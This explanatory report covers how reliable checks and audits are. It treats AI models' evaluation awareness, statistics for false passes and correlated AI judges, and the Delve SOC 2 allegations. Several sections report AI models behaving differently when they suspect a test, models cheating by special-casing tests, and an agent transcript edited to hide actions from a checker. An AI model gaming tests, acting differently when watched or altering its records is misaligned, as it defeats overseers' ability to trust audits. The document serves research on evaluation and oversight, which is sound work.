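Larger studies have measured whether models can tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench* (2026), Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues collected 413 transcripts of evaluations and 333 of real use. They showed the transcripts to 12 models and asked each model up to five questions about every transcript, such as whether it came from an evaluation. A transcript's score was the share of answers in which the model classified it as an evaluation.

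Li and colleagues report the result as AUROC, which is roughly the chance that a randomly chosen evaluation gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model did best. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and Anthropic has since released several stronger models.

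A model that can recognise a test when asked may not otherwise consider whether it is being tested, so developers also count how often a model mentions, unprompted, that it seems to be in a test. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares that rate in safety tests with the rate in real traffic. A higher rate in the tests suggests that they look artificial. The report acknowledges, however, that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that asking the model later can't show whether it recognised the test at the time.

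Another approach is to look for signs in a model's internal activity that it recognizes a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier could use this activity to separate test prompts from real ones in all six open models it studied, with an AUROC above 0.7.

By most measures, awareness is rising:

- In October 2025, Anthropic withheld the full results of some extreme scenarios, such as blackmail, because Claude Haiku 4.5 often stated that it was in a test, as a passage quoted by Willison (2025) explains. This was in effect an abstention.
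- In its system card (a safety report published with a model) for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports significantly more stated awareness than in prior models.
- Chinese models went from almost no awareness to nearly the American level within a few months, according to Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*.
- Researchers at the safety lab Apollo removed examples that mentioned testing from a small training run, and awareness still increased, according to a talk titled *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*.

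### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 gives the most direct recent figures on how often treating a situation as a test affects a model's choices. Researchers used tools that read the model's internal activity during safety audits, and an AI judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model treated the situation as a test and this shaped a substantive choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5.

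cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the card barely estimates how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. The objection is a serious one for anyone trying to use the figure. If Mythos 5.2 refused a harmful request only because it suspected a test, the audit produced a false pass. If it took a risk because it thought nothing was real, the audit may have produced a false fail. The 43 percent could include both.

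Some experiments suppress a model's awareness that it is being tested and measure how its behavior changes. Removing a model's reasoning about being in a test can increase covert actions, according to research cited in *Xeno-Interpretability*. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) also summarizes a finding that suppressing stated awareness made Claude Sonnet 4.5 more likely to misbehave in some scenarios. Suppression made Claude Mythos Preview more cooperative with misuse but had little effect on deception or power-seeking, according to hugobowne's notes on the model's system card, in *Evaluation Awareness*.

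Suppression may also make a model less capable in general. For this reason, one participant in a discussion on *igor ivanov's shortform* would put little weight on good behaviour by an altered model. Another replied that researchers can separate the two effects by also making random changes of a similar size to the model. That would help, but outside auditors rarely have the access to do it.

Other evidence suggests that recognizing a test often has little effect on behavior. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study in which only five of 25 models complied with requests at rates that differed by more than 1 percent between the two conditions. It also cites work in which stated awareness had a limited effect.

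In the OpenAI paper *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks in safety tests and in actual use. All six did worse in the tests than in comparable real situations. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. But telling it the evaluation's purpose changed its success rate substantially, and giving the wrong purpose moved the rate in the opposite direction from giving the right one.

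These results are compatible if a model's behaviour depends on what it thinks the tester wants. A model that guesses the test's purpose correctly can do what the test rewards, while one that guesses wrongly may fail even though it would have behaved acceptably in real use. A compliance auditor therefore can't assume that a pass is false just because the test was recognisable, or that being recognisable made no difference. METR, an independent evaluator, took a similar position on Claude Opus 4.6. It rated its agreement with the claim that the model could not be hiding misaligned goals as "Uncertain", partly because the model could recognise artificial traps, according to *where we are on evaluation awareness*.

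### What the remedies fix and cost

Four remedies can make a test more representative, but they address different failures.

| Remedy | Software that detects the test | Product fitted to the test | AI model that recognises the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unannounced tests | Only if the test itself is unusual | Partly | Rarely |
| Tests drawn from real traffic | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Hidden test cases | No | Yes | No |
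| Measurement in normal use | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the model notices the measurement |

**Unannounced tests** stop a company from preparing for a particular day. They are easy to run on a public website, which the auditor can simply visit, but harder on a product that the auditor must buy or get permission to access. Surprise alone would not have caught Volkswagen, because its software recognised the laboratory procedure, whatever the date. After the scandal, the EPA told carmakers that it was adding evaluations designed to look for defeat devices, according to Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen*. An AI model can likewise recognise an artificial scenario without advance notice of the test.

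It can be better to tell an AI agent that it is being watched, as long as it is also watched in normal use. On 60 of the tasks with one wrong test, Sonnet 5.5 cheated 22 times. When Ghosh added a sentence saying that an AI reviewer would read the transcript, the model cheated 8 times. The sentence "This session is recorded." reduced the number to 6, and an instruction not to special-case tests reduced it to 1. None of these sentences measurably reduced honest passes. A company can easily keep such a sentence in the agent's instructions permanently. If the sentence appears only during the audit, though, the agent will look more honest than it is in normal use.

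**Tests drawn from real traffic** use requests that customers have made instead of invented scenarios. This makes it harder for developers to fit a product to a known set of questions, and gives an AI model fewer signs that it is being tested. Ivanov reports making safety tests that models could not distinguish from real data. But software that recognises the test equipment will still detect the test, even if the requests are real.

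A method from OpenAI takes a real conversation, removes the last answer and has the model under test write a new one. Li and colleagues found that every model they asked rated conversations originally written by Claude models as more like real use, even after the model under test had rewritten the last nine messages. A developer comparing two models could therefore mistake a difference in source material for a difference in awareness of being tested.

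The main problems are access and privacy. An outside auditor usually doesn't have the operator's traffic records, and these may contain the personal information the audit is meant to protect. Rare emergencies may also be missing from the records, so the auditor still has to invent some cases.

**Hidden test cases** are the most direct remedy for code that fits the visible tests. Ghosh ran the original, correct tests on a copy of the agent's finished work, in a place the agent could not reach. Hidden tests reveal a fault only if they include the inputs that trigger it. In the business-day example, that means a correct test of the two special dates. Hidden tests can miss such inputs, so it also helps to have someone read the code. In Ghosh's study, an AI judge caught all 55 cheats, while fixed rules applied to the records caught 27.

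Ghosh's experiments cost $317.75 in model fees, but the correct tests already existed. For a new product, someone has to write a second set and keep it secret. That set becomes less useful over time, because a developer who keeps submitting new versions and learning the results will gradually fit the product to the hidden tests too. A system may also detect that it is being tested even when the test's contents are secret. Volkswagen's software could have passed a test with a secret pattern of speeds if it still detected the rollers, and an AI model can recognise an evaluation question it has never seen before.

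Measuring a system in normal use can address all three failures, because it doesn't rely on behaviour in a test. The road measurements did this for cars, and OpenAI is starting to track the gap between its safety tests and real use. A bank could compare how often its AI agent obtains consent from invented borrowers and from real ones. The cases have to be comparable, since real borrowers may ask for simpler loans. A small gap also takes many cases to detect.

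This remedy is slow, and customers bear the risk in the meantime. A company can't wait for real emergencies to find out whether its system handles them safely, so it still needs to test the system before release. It also needs records that the system can't change. In a scripted demonstration by Ghosh, one edit to the agent-side transcript hid two of the agent's actions from a simple automated checker, but both remained in a separate signed log that the agent could not reach.

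## How to estimate the chance that a pass is false

Suppose a company runs an automated check on 1,000 software repairs. The check passes 95 percent of the repairs that worked and 20 percent of those that failed, so its false-pass rate is 20 percent. The share of passes that are false also depends on how many of the 1,000 repairs worked.

| | 700 repairs worked | 300 repairs worked |
|---|---|---|
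| Good repairs that passed | 665 | 285 |
| Bad repairs that passed | 60 | 140 |
| All passes | 725 | 425 |
| False-pass share | 8% | 33% |

The checker is the same in both columns, but a pass is four times as likely to be wrong in the second. Bayes' rule gives the general formula. If g is the share of repairs that work, t the share of good repairs that pass and f the false-pass rate, then:

false-pass share = f(1 − g) / (f(1 − g) + tg)

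*Odds Law* (2026) states the same rule using odds, which are easier to calculate mentally. A pass multiplies the odds that a repair works by t/f, here 0.95/0.20, or 4.75. Odds of 7 to 3 become about 11 to 1, and odds of 3 to 7 become about 2 to 1.

The formula also shows that reducing false passes would help more here than passing more good repairs. Halving the false-pass rate would lower the false-pass share from 8.3 to 4.3 percent, while passing all 700 good repairs would lower it only to 7.9 percent.

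### Trying again until something passes

A team whose repair fails the check can run the check again. If a bad repair has an independent 20 percent chance of passing each time, its chance of passing at least once is 49 percent in three tries (1 − 0.8³) and 89 percent in ten. Someone who sees only the last result can't tell how many tries came before it, so the record should include every try.

Repeated runs can also make a check stricter, if the company decides beforehand how to combine them:

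| Rule | Good repairs that pass | Bad repairs that pass |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 95% | 20% |
| At least one pass in three runs | over 99.9% | 49% |
| At least two passes in three runs | 99% | 10% |
| Three passes in three runs | 86% | 0.8% |

These figures are for independent runs. But a false-pass rate of 20 percent could mean that one bad repair in five passes every run and the others never pass. In that case, all four rules pass 20 percent of the bad repairs.

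AI judges often make the same mistakes, so repeating a check may not lower the chance of a false pass. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) examined the verdicts of eight AI judges on answers to mathematics problems. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers passed at least six of the eight judges. Taking the majority verdict from nine calls instead of one raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 51 to 53 percent. On a set of science questions, the same procedure cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter, so a company has to find out whether repeated calls reduce false passes in its own checks.

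Consistent answers aren't a sign of accuracy either. Rhodes had a model read the same facts from a record five times. The model gave the same answer every time for 9 of the 13 predicates that a fixed check could settle, and for 5 of the 7 that needed judgment.

Asking for a new repair after each failure is different from rechecking the old one, as *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) also notes. Suppose each new repair has a 30 percent chance of working. Then 14 percent of attempts are wrong but pass, and 42.5 percent pass altogether. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) shows that the first repair to pass is wrong with probability 14/42.5, or 33 percent, however many attempts it took. Allowing more attempts raises the chance of getting a pass but doesn't change the chance that the pass is false.

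In practice, repeated repair attempts can make a pass less trustworthy, because some faults are much harder to fix than others. Suppose a company has 500 easy faults and 500 hard ones. Attempted repairs work 70 percent of the time on the easy faults and never on the hard ones. After one attempt at each fault, 28 percent of the passes are false. If the company allows up to ten attempts per fault, nearly all the easy faults get a pass, but so do 446 of the hard ones, and 52 percent of the passes are false.

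Real tasks vary in this way. In Iyengar's data, one small model solved mathematics problems on 27 percent of attempts on average, but almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. A company should therefore limit the number of attempts and trust a repair that passed on the eighth attempt less than one that passed on the first.

### Adding a second checker

Another option is to require passes from two checkers. If each passes 20 percent of bad repairs and their errors are independent, both pass a bad repair only 4 percent of the time. If they make identical errors, the rate stays at 20 percent. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for everything in between:

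chance that both pass = f₁f₂ + ρ√(f₁(1 − f₁)f₂(1 − f₂))

Here f₁ and f₂ are the two checkers' false-pass rates, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if both checkers make the same errors. If both rates are 20 percent, the chance that both checkers give a false pass is 4 percent plus 16 percent times ρ.

Gorbett and colleagues measured ρ for pairs drawn from 15 open models that judged the same true and false claims. It averaged 0.25 for the models' text answers, after an adjustment for their tendency to say yes. In the repair example, a ρ of 0.25 would give a combined false-pass rate of 8 percent. The second checker is still worthwhile, but the two together would pass twice as many bad repairs as they would if their errors were independent.

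Choosing models from different developers helped little when Gorbett and colleagues tested it with probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. With one type of probe, the correlation was 0.36 within a model family and 0.26 across families, but the share of false claims that both probes accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another type, that share was slightly higher across families. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent, so it makes more sense to measure a particular pair than to rely on its models coming from different developers.

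Larger panels have the same problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

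By the same formula, a panel of similar judges would be equivalent to at most about 2.6 independent votes, however many judges it had. The panel's majority was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for its best member and about 94 percent for a simulated panel of independent judges. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions. When they were unanimous, they were wrong about 9 percent of the time.

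Other tests also found that models tend to share mistakes:

- In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), when two models were both wrong on a multiple-choice question, they picked the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time.
- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent.

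Kohli's panel included models such as GPT-4o that are now well behind the best. Newer models should make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those mistakes may be common to several models. Gorbett and colleagues cite earlier work in which errors became more correlated as models became more capable.

Some shared errors can be detected without human help. Gorbett and colleagues paired each claim with its opposite, so that exactly one was true. If two checkers both accept "the form sends the request" and "the form does not send the request", they must share an error. Suppose two checkers both accept the false statement in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those they both accept the true statement too. The test shows that they share at least 6 errors, but it misses the other 4 because a checker that accepts the false statement and rejects the true one looks consistent.

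A second checker is likely to add more if it uses different evidence. For example, it could be a program that looks for the opt-out request in the company's database.

### Planting known faults

All these calculations need a false-pass rate, and a vendor's published figure may not apply to the company's own cases. The company can measure the rate directly by giving the checker cases that are known to be bad. For example, it can copy its website, disconnect the opt-out form from the database and see whether the checker still passes it. Waiting for real faults would take much longer, because if 1 percent of cases are bad, the company would have to examine about 10,000 to find 100.

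Suppose the company plants 100 faults and the checker passes 20. The best estimate of the false-pass rate is 20 percent, but the usual 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 13 to 29 percent. The company also needs to measure how many known good cases pass.

The planted faults have to resemble the real ones. A form with its button missing is much easier to catch than one that loses requests from customers whose names contain an apostrophe. A good source is past repairs that passed a check but later turned out to be wrong, though a set made up only of these would be harder than average. Mixing the planted cases into ordinary work also helps keep staff and AI checkers from recognizing them.

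The company should repeat the test whenever it changes the system that writes the repairs. Iyengar compared 17 models on programming tasks, using a basic set of tests as the checker and a more thorough set to determine which programs were correct. The basic tests passed 1.5 percent of wrong programs by the weak model Vicuna-7B but 31 percent of those by GPT-4o. Stronger models probably make subtler mistakes, so upgrading the repair system may raise the checker's false-pass rate even if the checker stays the same.

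### Re-checking a sample of passes

Planted faults measure the false-pass rate. People can estimate the false-pass share by re-checking a random sample of passes. If they find 8 false passes in a sample of 100, the estimate is 8 percent.

If they find none, the false-pass share could still be above zero. Suppose it is p. The chance that n randomly chosen passes are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still produce a clean sample 5 percent of the time is the solution of:

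(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If a sample of n passes contains no false ones, we can say with 95 percent confidence that the share of all passes that are false is at most about 3/n, unless n is very small. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. The limit is therefore about 5 percent for a sample of 60 and 1 percent for a sample of 300. One false pass among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6 percent.

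The 3/n limit assumes that the reviewers catch every false pass. If they catch only half, the limit doubles to 6/n, or 2 percent for a clean sample of 300. Human reviewers do miss things, as Rosset and colleagues found when they re-checked another benchmark's labels.

The chance of a false pass also depends on who picks the sample. Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, consider a company with 1,000 records, 10 of them bad, that must show an auditor a random 100. A single random draw misses all 10 bad records 35 percent of the time. If the company secretly makes five draws and shows the auditor the best one, it passes 88 percent of the time.

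To stop a company from redrawing an audit sample until it likes the result, the audit can require it to register a digital fingerprint of every record before anyone knows which records will be checked. A few seconds later, a public source of random numbers that neither the company nor the auditor controls picks the sample. The company can register only one set of records under the name agreed for the audit, so it can't try again with a different set. But the sample will still mislead the auditor if the company never registered the bad records.

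A 10 percent sample is also likely to miss rare faults. Karamuk and colleagues calculate that it has a more than 99 percent chance of catching at least one bad item when there are 50, but only a 10 percent chance when there is one.

### Correcting the observed pass rate

A checker's pass rate usually differs from the share of cases that are actually good. In the example, 72.5 percent of repairs passed when 70 percent worked, and 42.5 percent passed when only 30 percent worked. The pass rate overstated the share of working repairs by more when fewer repairs worked.

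*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. In the notation used here, it is:

share of good cases = (pass rate − f) / (t − f)

For the 1,000 repairs, this gives (0.725 − 0.20) / (0.95 − 0.20) = 0.70, which is the correct share of good repairs. The other 30 percent are bad, and 20 percent of those pass, so 6 percent of all repairs are false passes. In total, 72.5 percent of repairs pass, so the share of passes that are false is 6 / 72.5, or 8.3 percent.

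The accuracy of the answer depends on the estimates of t and f. If the planted faults put f between 13 and 29 percent, the false-pass share could be anywhere from about 5 to 14 percent, even if t is known exactly. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) give a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in both error rates. They also suggest starting with about 10 known-good and 10 known-bad cases, then using the results to decide which kind to collect more of.

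The correction becomes unstable when a checker is barely better than guessing, because t − f is then close to zero and dividing by it magnifies every error. It can also give impossible rates when there are very few labelled cases. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one specificity estimate (equivalent to 1 − f) was based on only three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

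*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had a better basis for this correction. The researchers used an AI to decide whether pairs of peer-review comments made similar points. They first measured its accuracy on 70 similar pairs and 94 dissimilar ones, then applied the correction to a set of 65,704 pairs. To show how uncertain the results were, they recalculated them 10,000 times, randomly varying the data and error rates.

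A checker's error rates can vary with the system whose work it checks, so rates measured on one system may not apply to another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports that t − f for one AI judge was 0.38 when it marked biology answers by one model, but only 0.09 when it marked answers by another. Using the same error rates for both models could lead someone to conclude confidently that the worse model was better. A company comparing two repair vendors should therefore measure the checker's errors separately for each.

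### Combining many AI verdicts with a few human ones

An AI checker can judge every case cheaply but makes systematic mistakes, while people are more reliable but can judge only a few. Prediction-powered inference combines the two. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) credits the method to Angelopoulos and colleagues in 2023. In its simplest form, it works as follows:

estimate = AI's pass rate on all cases + (people's pass rate − AI's pass rate, both on the re-checked cases)

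Suppose an AI passes 72.5 percent of a very large set of repairs. People re-check a random 100 and find that 71 work, while the AI had passed 76 of the same 100. The AI's pass rate was 5 percentage points too high on the sample, so the estimate for the whole set is 72.5 − 5, or 67.5 percent. This method does not need t or f, and the AI's bias cancels out on average.

Combining the AI's verdicts with human checks saves human work because the AI and the people usually agree, so the differences between their verdicts vary less than the human verdicts do. For the checker in the example, 100 human checks used this way give a margin of error of about 6 percentage points either way, compared with 9 from the human checks alone. Getting a 6-point margin without the AI would take about 220 human checks.

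This estimates how many repairs work, not how many passes are false. If people re-check only passes, the checker's verdict is always the same, so it adds no information. The company would need something that varies among the passes, such as the checker's confidence or a second AI's verdict.

*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reduces the human work further by sending people more of the cases where the human verdict is hard to predict. Every case has some chance of selection, and the lower that chance, the more the case counts if selected. A case with a 10 percent chance counts ten times, to stand for similar cases that nobody checked. On one dataset of chatbot comparisons, the method needed about 870 human verdicts to reach a set precision, compared with about 1,100 for the best existing method.

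The method also lets an auditor stop as soon as the estimate is precise enough. With an ordinary 95 percent interval, an auditor who looks at the results every day and stops when they seem convincing will be wrong more than 5 percent of the time.

Combining AI ratings with human ratings sometimes reduces the human work only slightly. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) found that AI ratings added only a little precision to workers' own ratings. Kohli cites a proof that when the judge is no more capable than the model it judges, no method of this kind can cut the human work by more than half.

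### What the estimates leave out

A false-pass rate measured with planted faults covers only the kinds of fault that someone thought to plant. Suppose 10 percent of the bad repairs have faults the check doesn't cover, so they always pass, and the checker passes 20 percent of the rest. The real false-pass rate is then 28 percent. If 700 of 1,000 repairs are good, the share of passes that are false rises from 8 to 11 percent. People can find these faults by re-checking a sample of passes, but only if they use different methods from the checker.

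The estimates also apply only to the system as it was on the day of the test. If the company then releases ten updates, each with a 1 percent chance of undoing a repair, about 17 percent of the repairs that passed will not be working afterward, either because an update undid them or because they never worked.

The chance of a false pass is harder to estimate when an opponent is trying to get one. A false-pass rate of 20 percent is an average over ordinary mistakes, but an attacker, a dishonest supplier or an AI agent trained to get passes isn't limited to those. An opponent that can submit as many versions as it likes can search for one that passes, and the false-pass rate for its final submission may be close to 100 percent. Hidden tests and limits on the number of submissions make this harder, as do random human checks if every pass has some chance of being selected.

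### When to pay for a human check

Let q be the false-pass share, d the share of false passes that a person would catch, L the cost of a false pass and c the cost of a human check. Checking a pass by hand is worthwhile if:

q × d × L > c

Suppose a human check costs $200, a false pass costs $5,000 and people catch 90 percent of false passes. Human checks pay for themselves if more than 4.4 percent of passes are false. At 8.3 percent, each check prevents $372 of losses on average, so the company should check every pass. If a false pass cost only $1,000, each check would prevent about $74 of losses, which is less than the check costs, so the company should accept the passes without checking them.

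The estimate of q is uncertain, so it's safer to use the upper end of its range. If a random sample of n passes is clean, 3/n is an upper limit on q × d, the chance that a reviewer finds a pass to be false. The company can stop checking every pass once n is larger than 3L/c. With the first set of costs, that is 3 × 5,000/200, or 75 passes. If a false pass could cost $5 million, the company would need a clean sample of 75,000, so it should probably keep checking every pass.

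An average can also hide differences in risk between types of repair. Suppose the 725 passes consist of 600 routine repairs, 12 of them false, and 125 repairs to the login system, 48 of them false. Checking the login repairs costs $25,000 and prevents about $216,000 of losses, while checking the routine ones costs $120,000 and prevents only $54,000.

A stricter checker also rejects more good repairs. In Iyengar's example, an AI coding agent had one attempt at each of 492 software problems. Submitting every attempt solved 32.5 percent of the problems. Submitting only those that an AI checker rated above 50 percent solved 25.1 percent, because the checker rejected some correct repairs and the agent had no second attempt. With four or more attempts per problem, a strict threshold became worthwhile.

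Even if the company accepts the routine repairs without a full human check, it should re-check a few at random each month. Otherwise it won't notice if the share of false passes among them rises from 2 percent to 10 percent.

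## Who runs the check and who answers for it

Many companies commission a check because a customer or regulator has asked for a certificate. Since a pass will win the contract or satisfy the regulator, they have less reason to find out how often the checker is wrong than a company that wants to know whether its opt-out form works. The people a false pass would hurt, such as a shop's customers, usually don't pay for the check or see the evidence.

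This conflict of interest can distort a check even if nobody forges evidence, and a more accurate AI model would not prevent that. Suppose a shop pays a vendor to check its opt-out process. If the vendor chooses the test, it can examine only the form on the home page and ignore the customer list that the shop sends to partners every Friday. If the vendor holds the evidence, it can keep the run that passed and discard the two that failed. If it issues the result, it can report an abstention as "no problems found".

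The vendor has a reason to be lenient, because a client that fails may move to a competitor. An auditor that gets most of its work through that vendor has a similar reason. Both have reputations to protect, and the auditor may have a licence to lose, but a client notices a failed audit immediately and may never learn that a pass was wrong.

Cheap automated checks can make the problem worse. A company can privately try several checkers and submit only the report from the one that passed it. A vendor can also produce hundreds of reports from one template, as an anonymous critic accused the start-up Delve of doing in March 2026.

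### The allegations against Delve

Delve sells software that helps companies get security certifications, mainly SOC 2 reports, which large American companies often demand from their software suppliers. In a SOC 2 audit, the supplier describes its system and lists its security controls, such as background checks on new staff. An independent accounting firm then designs and runs tests of those controls and writes the conclusions. A Type II report covers how well the controls worked over a period, which was typically three months for Delve's clients.

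According to *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), the company Delve wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions itself before any auditor had seen the evidence, and audit firms then signed the reports without real testing. DeepDelver is the pseudonym of someone who worked for a Delve customer and compared notes with people at other customers. Much of the evidence comes from a Delve spreadsheet that had been public and linked to hundreds of draft audit reports.

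According to DeepDelver, whose employer was a Delve customer, the employer could publish a web page about its security before doing any work, and the page listed a penetration test (an authorised attack on a system to find its weaknesses) that never took place. Board minutes and a risk assessment came already filled in. The records showed that some employees had completed security training when they had done none. When Delve's AI answered a buyer's security questionnaire with similar false claims, the employer kept quiet because it wanted the sale. If this account is accurate, the customer was partly a victim but also benefited from the false claims.

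Delve denies the central charge. Its *Response to Misleading Claims* says that Delve's software gathers information and provides a draft, and that licensed auditors, not Delve, then test the controls independently and issue the final compliance report. Delve attributes the similar wording to standard frameworks and says the ready-made minutes and policies are templates for customers to review and edit.

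Karun Kaushik, Delve's chief executive, apologised to customers for the inconvenience in a later statement, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*. He wrote that the company had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". Delve dropped some audit firms and halted all automation that interacted with audits. Kaushik also accused the critic of buying the service under false pretences, stealing data and using it for a smear campaign. Such a theft would be serious, but it would not by itself make the spreadsheet's contents wrong.

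### Comparing hundreds of reports

SOC 2 reports are confidential, so a customer can't normally compare its own with anyone else's. The leak made 494 of them available together, including 259 Type II reports. DeepDelver found the pattern with little more than a text search.

| Simple test | Reported result | Could a shared template explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Search every report for one sentence about device security | 493 of 494 reports contained it | Yes |
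| Compare the results for four controls in the Type II reports | All 259 had the same results | Only if auditors replaced the results later |
| Match each result to its control | In all 259, the result for cyber insurance was about security incidents | Yes, but an auditor who had tested the control should have noticed |
| Read the unfinished drafts | They had test results and conclusions before the customer had described its system | Only if the results were placeholders |
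| Look up entries with nonsense names, such as "g" | They also produced draft reports | Yes, if staff were testing the software |
| Compare the licence number with the cover | One report had one audit firm's cover and another firm's number | Yes, as a copying error |
| Compare drafts with final reports | The examples differed only in the auditor's signature | No, if auditors were supposed to add their own findings |

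In the one report without the usual sentence, the customer had written its own detailed description of its security, but the tests and results were the same as those in the other reports.

Standard frameworks are a poor explanation for identical results, though they can explain why hundreds of reports list the same controls, and perhaps the same tests. According to all 259 Type II reports, the audited company had no security incidents, no significant changes among key staff and no departing customers during the period. Even if each company had a 95 percent chance of keeping all its customers for three months, which is generous, the chance that 259 unconnected companies would all do so is 0.95²⁵⁹, or about 1 in 590,000.

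The main weakness in the case against Delve is that the leaked files were drafts. An auditor could have carried out real tests afterwards and replaced the placeholders. DeepDelver reports that the final versions contained no such changes for any company in the spreadsheet, but gives only a few examples. The spreadsheet also mostly covered one audit firm's work, whereas Delve says it has more than 1,700 customers. The auditors' working papers could settle whether the controls were tested. If they were, the papers should record which accounts the auditors examined, when, and what they found.

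If the allegations are true, no person or AI judged the evidence in these audits, so the accuracy of AI judges would not matter here. According to DeepDelver, Delve's staff told customers that no client had ever failed an audit. If every client gets a certificate, a buyer can't use it to tell which clients comply. DeepDelver also says the product has almost no AI, which Delve disputes.

Checks by prospective customers were one ordinary safeguard that did work. Some of the large companies that DeepDelver's employer hoped to sell to were not satisfied with a SOC 2 report and asked for the evidence behind it, such as penetration test results. The employer had no results to show and lost several deals while it tried to catch up.

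### What happened next

Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Delve, removed the company from its programme. One of the founders called this just "parting ways", according to The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper.

Delve also faces a class action, filed in the federal court for the Northern District of California on 21 April 2026, according to WeMoral's article *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*. WeMoral sells whistleblowing software, and its timeline of the case ends with that filing and lists no ruling or government investigation. A complaint contains only the plaintiffs' side, so the lawsuit does not establish that the audits were fake.

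ComplianceHub.Wiki also describes a class action that links Delve to a data breach at Mercor, which had been working with Meta. However, one of the earliest lawsuits over the breach, filed on 1 April, names only Mercor. People whose data has leaked have reason to first sue the company that held it, regardless of who certified its security.

The accounting profession has responded by scrutinizing auditors more closely. The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), which sets the standards for SOC 2 audits, runs peer reviews in which accountants inspect other firms' work. According to the Journal of Accountancy, an audit does not meet professional standards if the firm does not adapt it to the client and so produces identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests for different clients. The AICPA also planned to expand its oversight of peer reviews from 1 June, according to CertPro.

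Reviewers may compare about five of a firm's SOC 2 audits with each other and with earlier years' reports, according to Bright Defense's *SOC 2 Audit Quality Faces New Pressure As Vendor Risk Grows*. A reviewer needs at least two copied reports to see that they match. Five audits are enough if the firm copies every report, but if it copies only one in ten, a random sample of five will include two or more copies only about 8 percent of the time.

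AI could also make copying much harder to detect. A model can reword 494 reports and invent believable differences between them, and a text search would then find nothing. A reviewer would have to check whether the results are true, for example by repeating a test or by comparing a report's claim of "no significant changes among key staff" with the company's press releases.

### Safeguards and their limits

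The most basic safeguard is that nobody certifies a system they designed. SOC 2 audits and FedRAMP both have such a rule, but a vendor can formally comply and still choose the auditor. After the allegations, Delve offered customers a free second audit by an independent, accredited firm, and put customers and auditors in direct contact. Direct contact is an improvement because customers can ask what the auditor tested, but Delve still makes the introduction and presumably pays the auditor. A better arrangement would be for an industry body to assign auditors at random and pay them from a shared fund, so that lenient auditors get no extra work. This would probably be slower, and some auditors would know less about the systems they were assigned.

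The same rule makes sense for AI checkers. In Marino and Lane's design for "computational compliance", a Mechanic repairs the violations that an Inspector finds. This can help a company keep a frequently changing system within the rules. But if the Mechanic keeps revising the system until the Inspector passes it, some of the final passes will happen because the Inspector missed a violation. A certificate for outsiders should therefore depend on another checker, with test cases that neither the Inspector nor the Mechanic has seen.

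Another safeguard is to collect evidence that the checked company can't edit. DeepDelver says most of Delve's supposed connections to other software were just places to upload screenshots, while Delve says it has more than 120 automated integrations. An employee can take a screenshot of the one laptop with the right settings. A program that reads the settings of every laptop makes this harder, particularly if it stores the results, including those from failed runs, where the company can't change them. The company still influences what goes into the record, because a manager can mark an untrained employee as trained, and secure storage won't correct the false entry.

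Other people should also be able to reproduce the result. With a full record of the test, a second assessor can repeat the check, or at least judge the same evidence again. But reproducing a result doesn't prove it correct, because a query that looks only at the Admins group will miss the contractor's account every time. If the second result differs, that may be only because the system has changed.

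Publishing all the evidence would make checks easier to reproduce but could help attackers. The leaked Delve drafts included signatures and confidential diagrams of customers' systems. A company could instead give the full record to a regulator or peer reviewer and publish only a digital fingerprint of it, which would reveal any later changes to the record.

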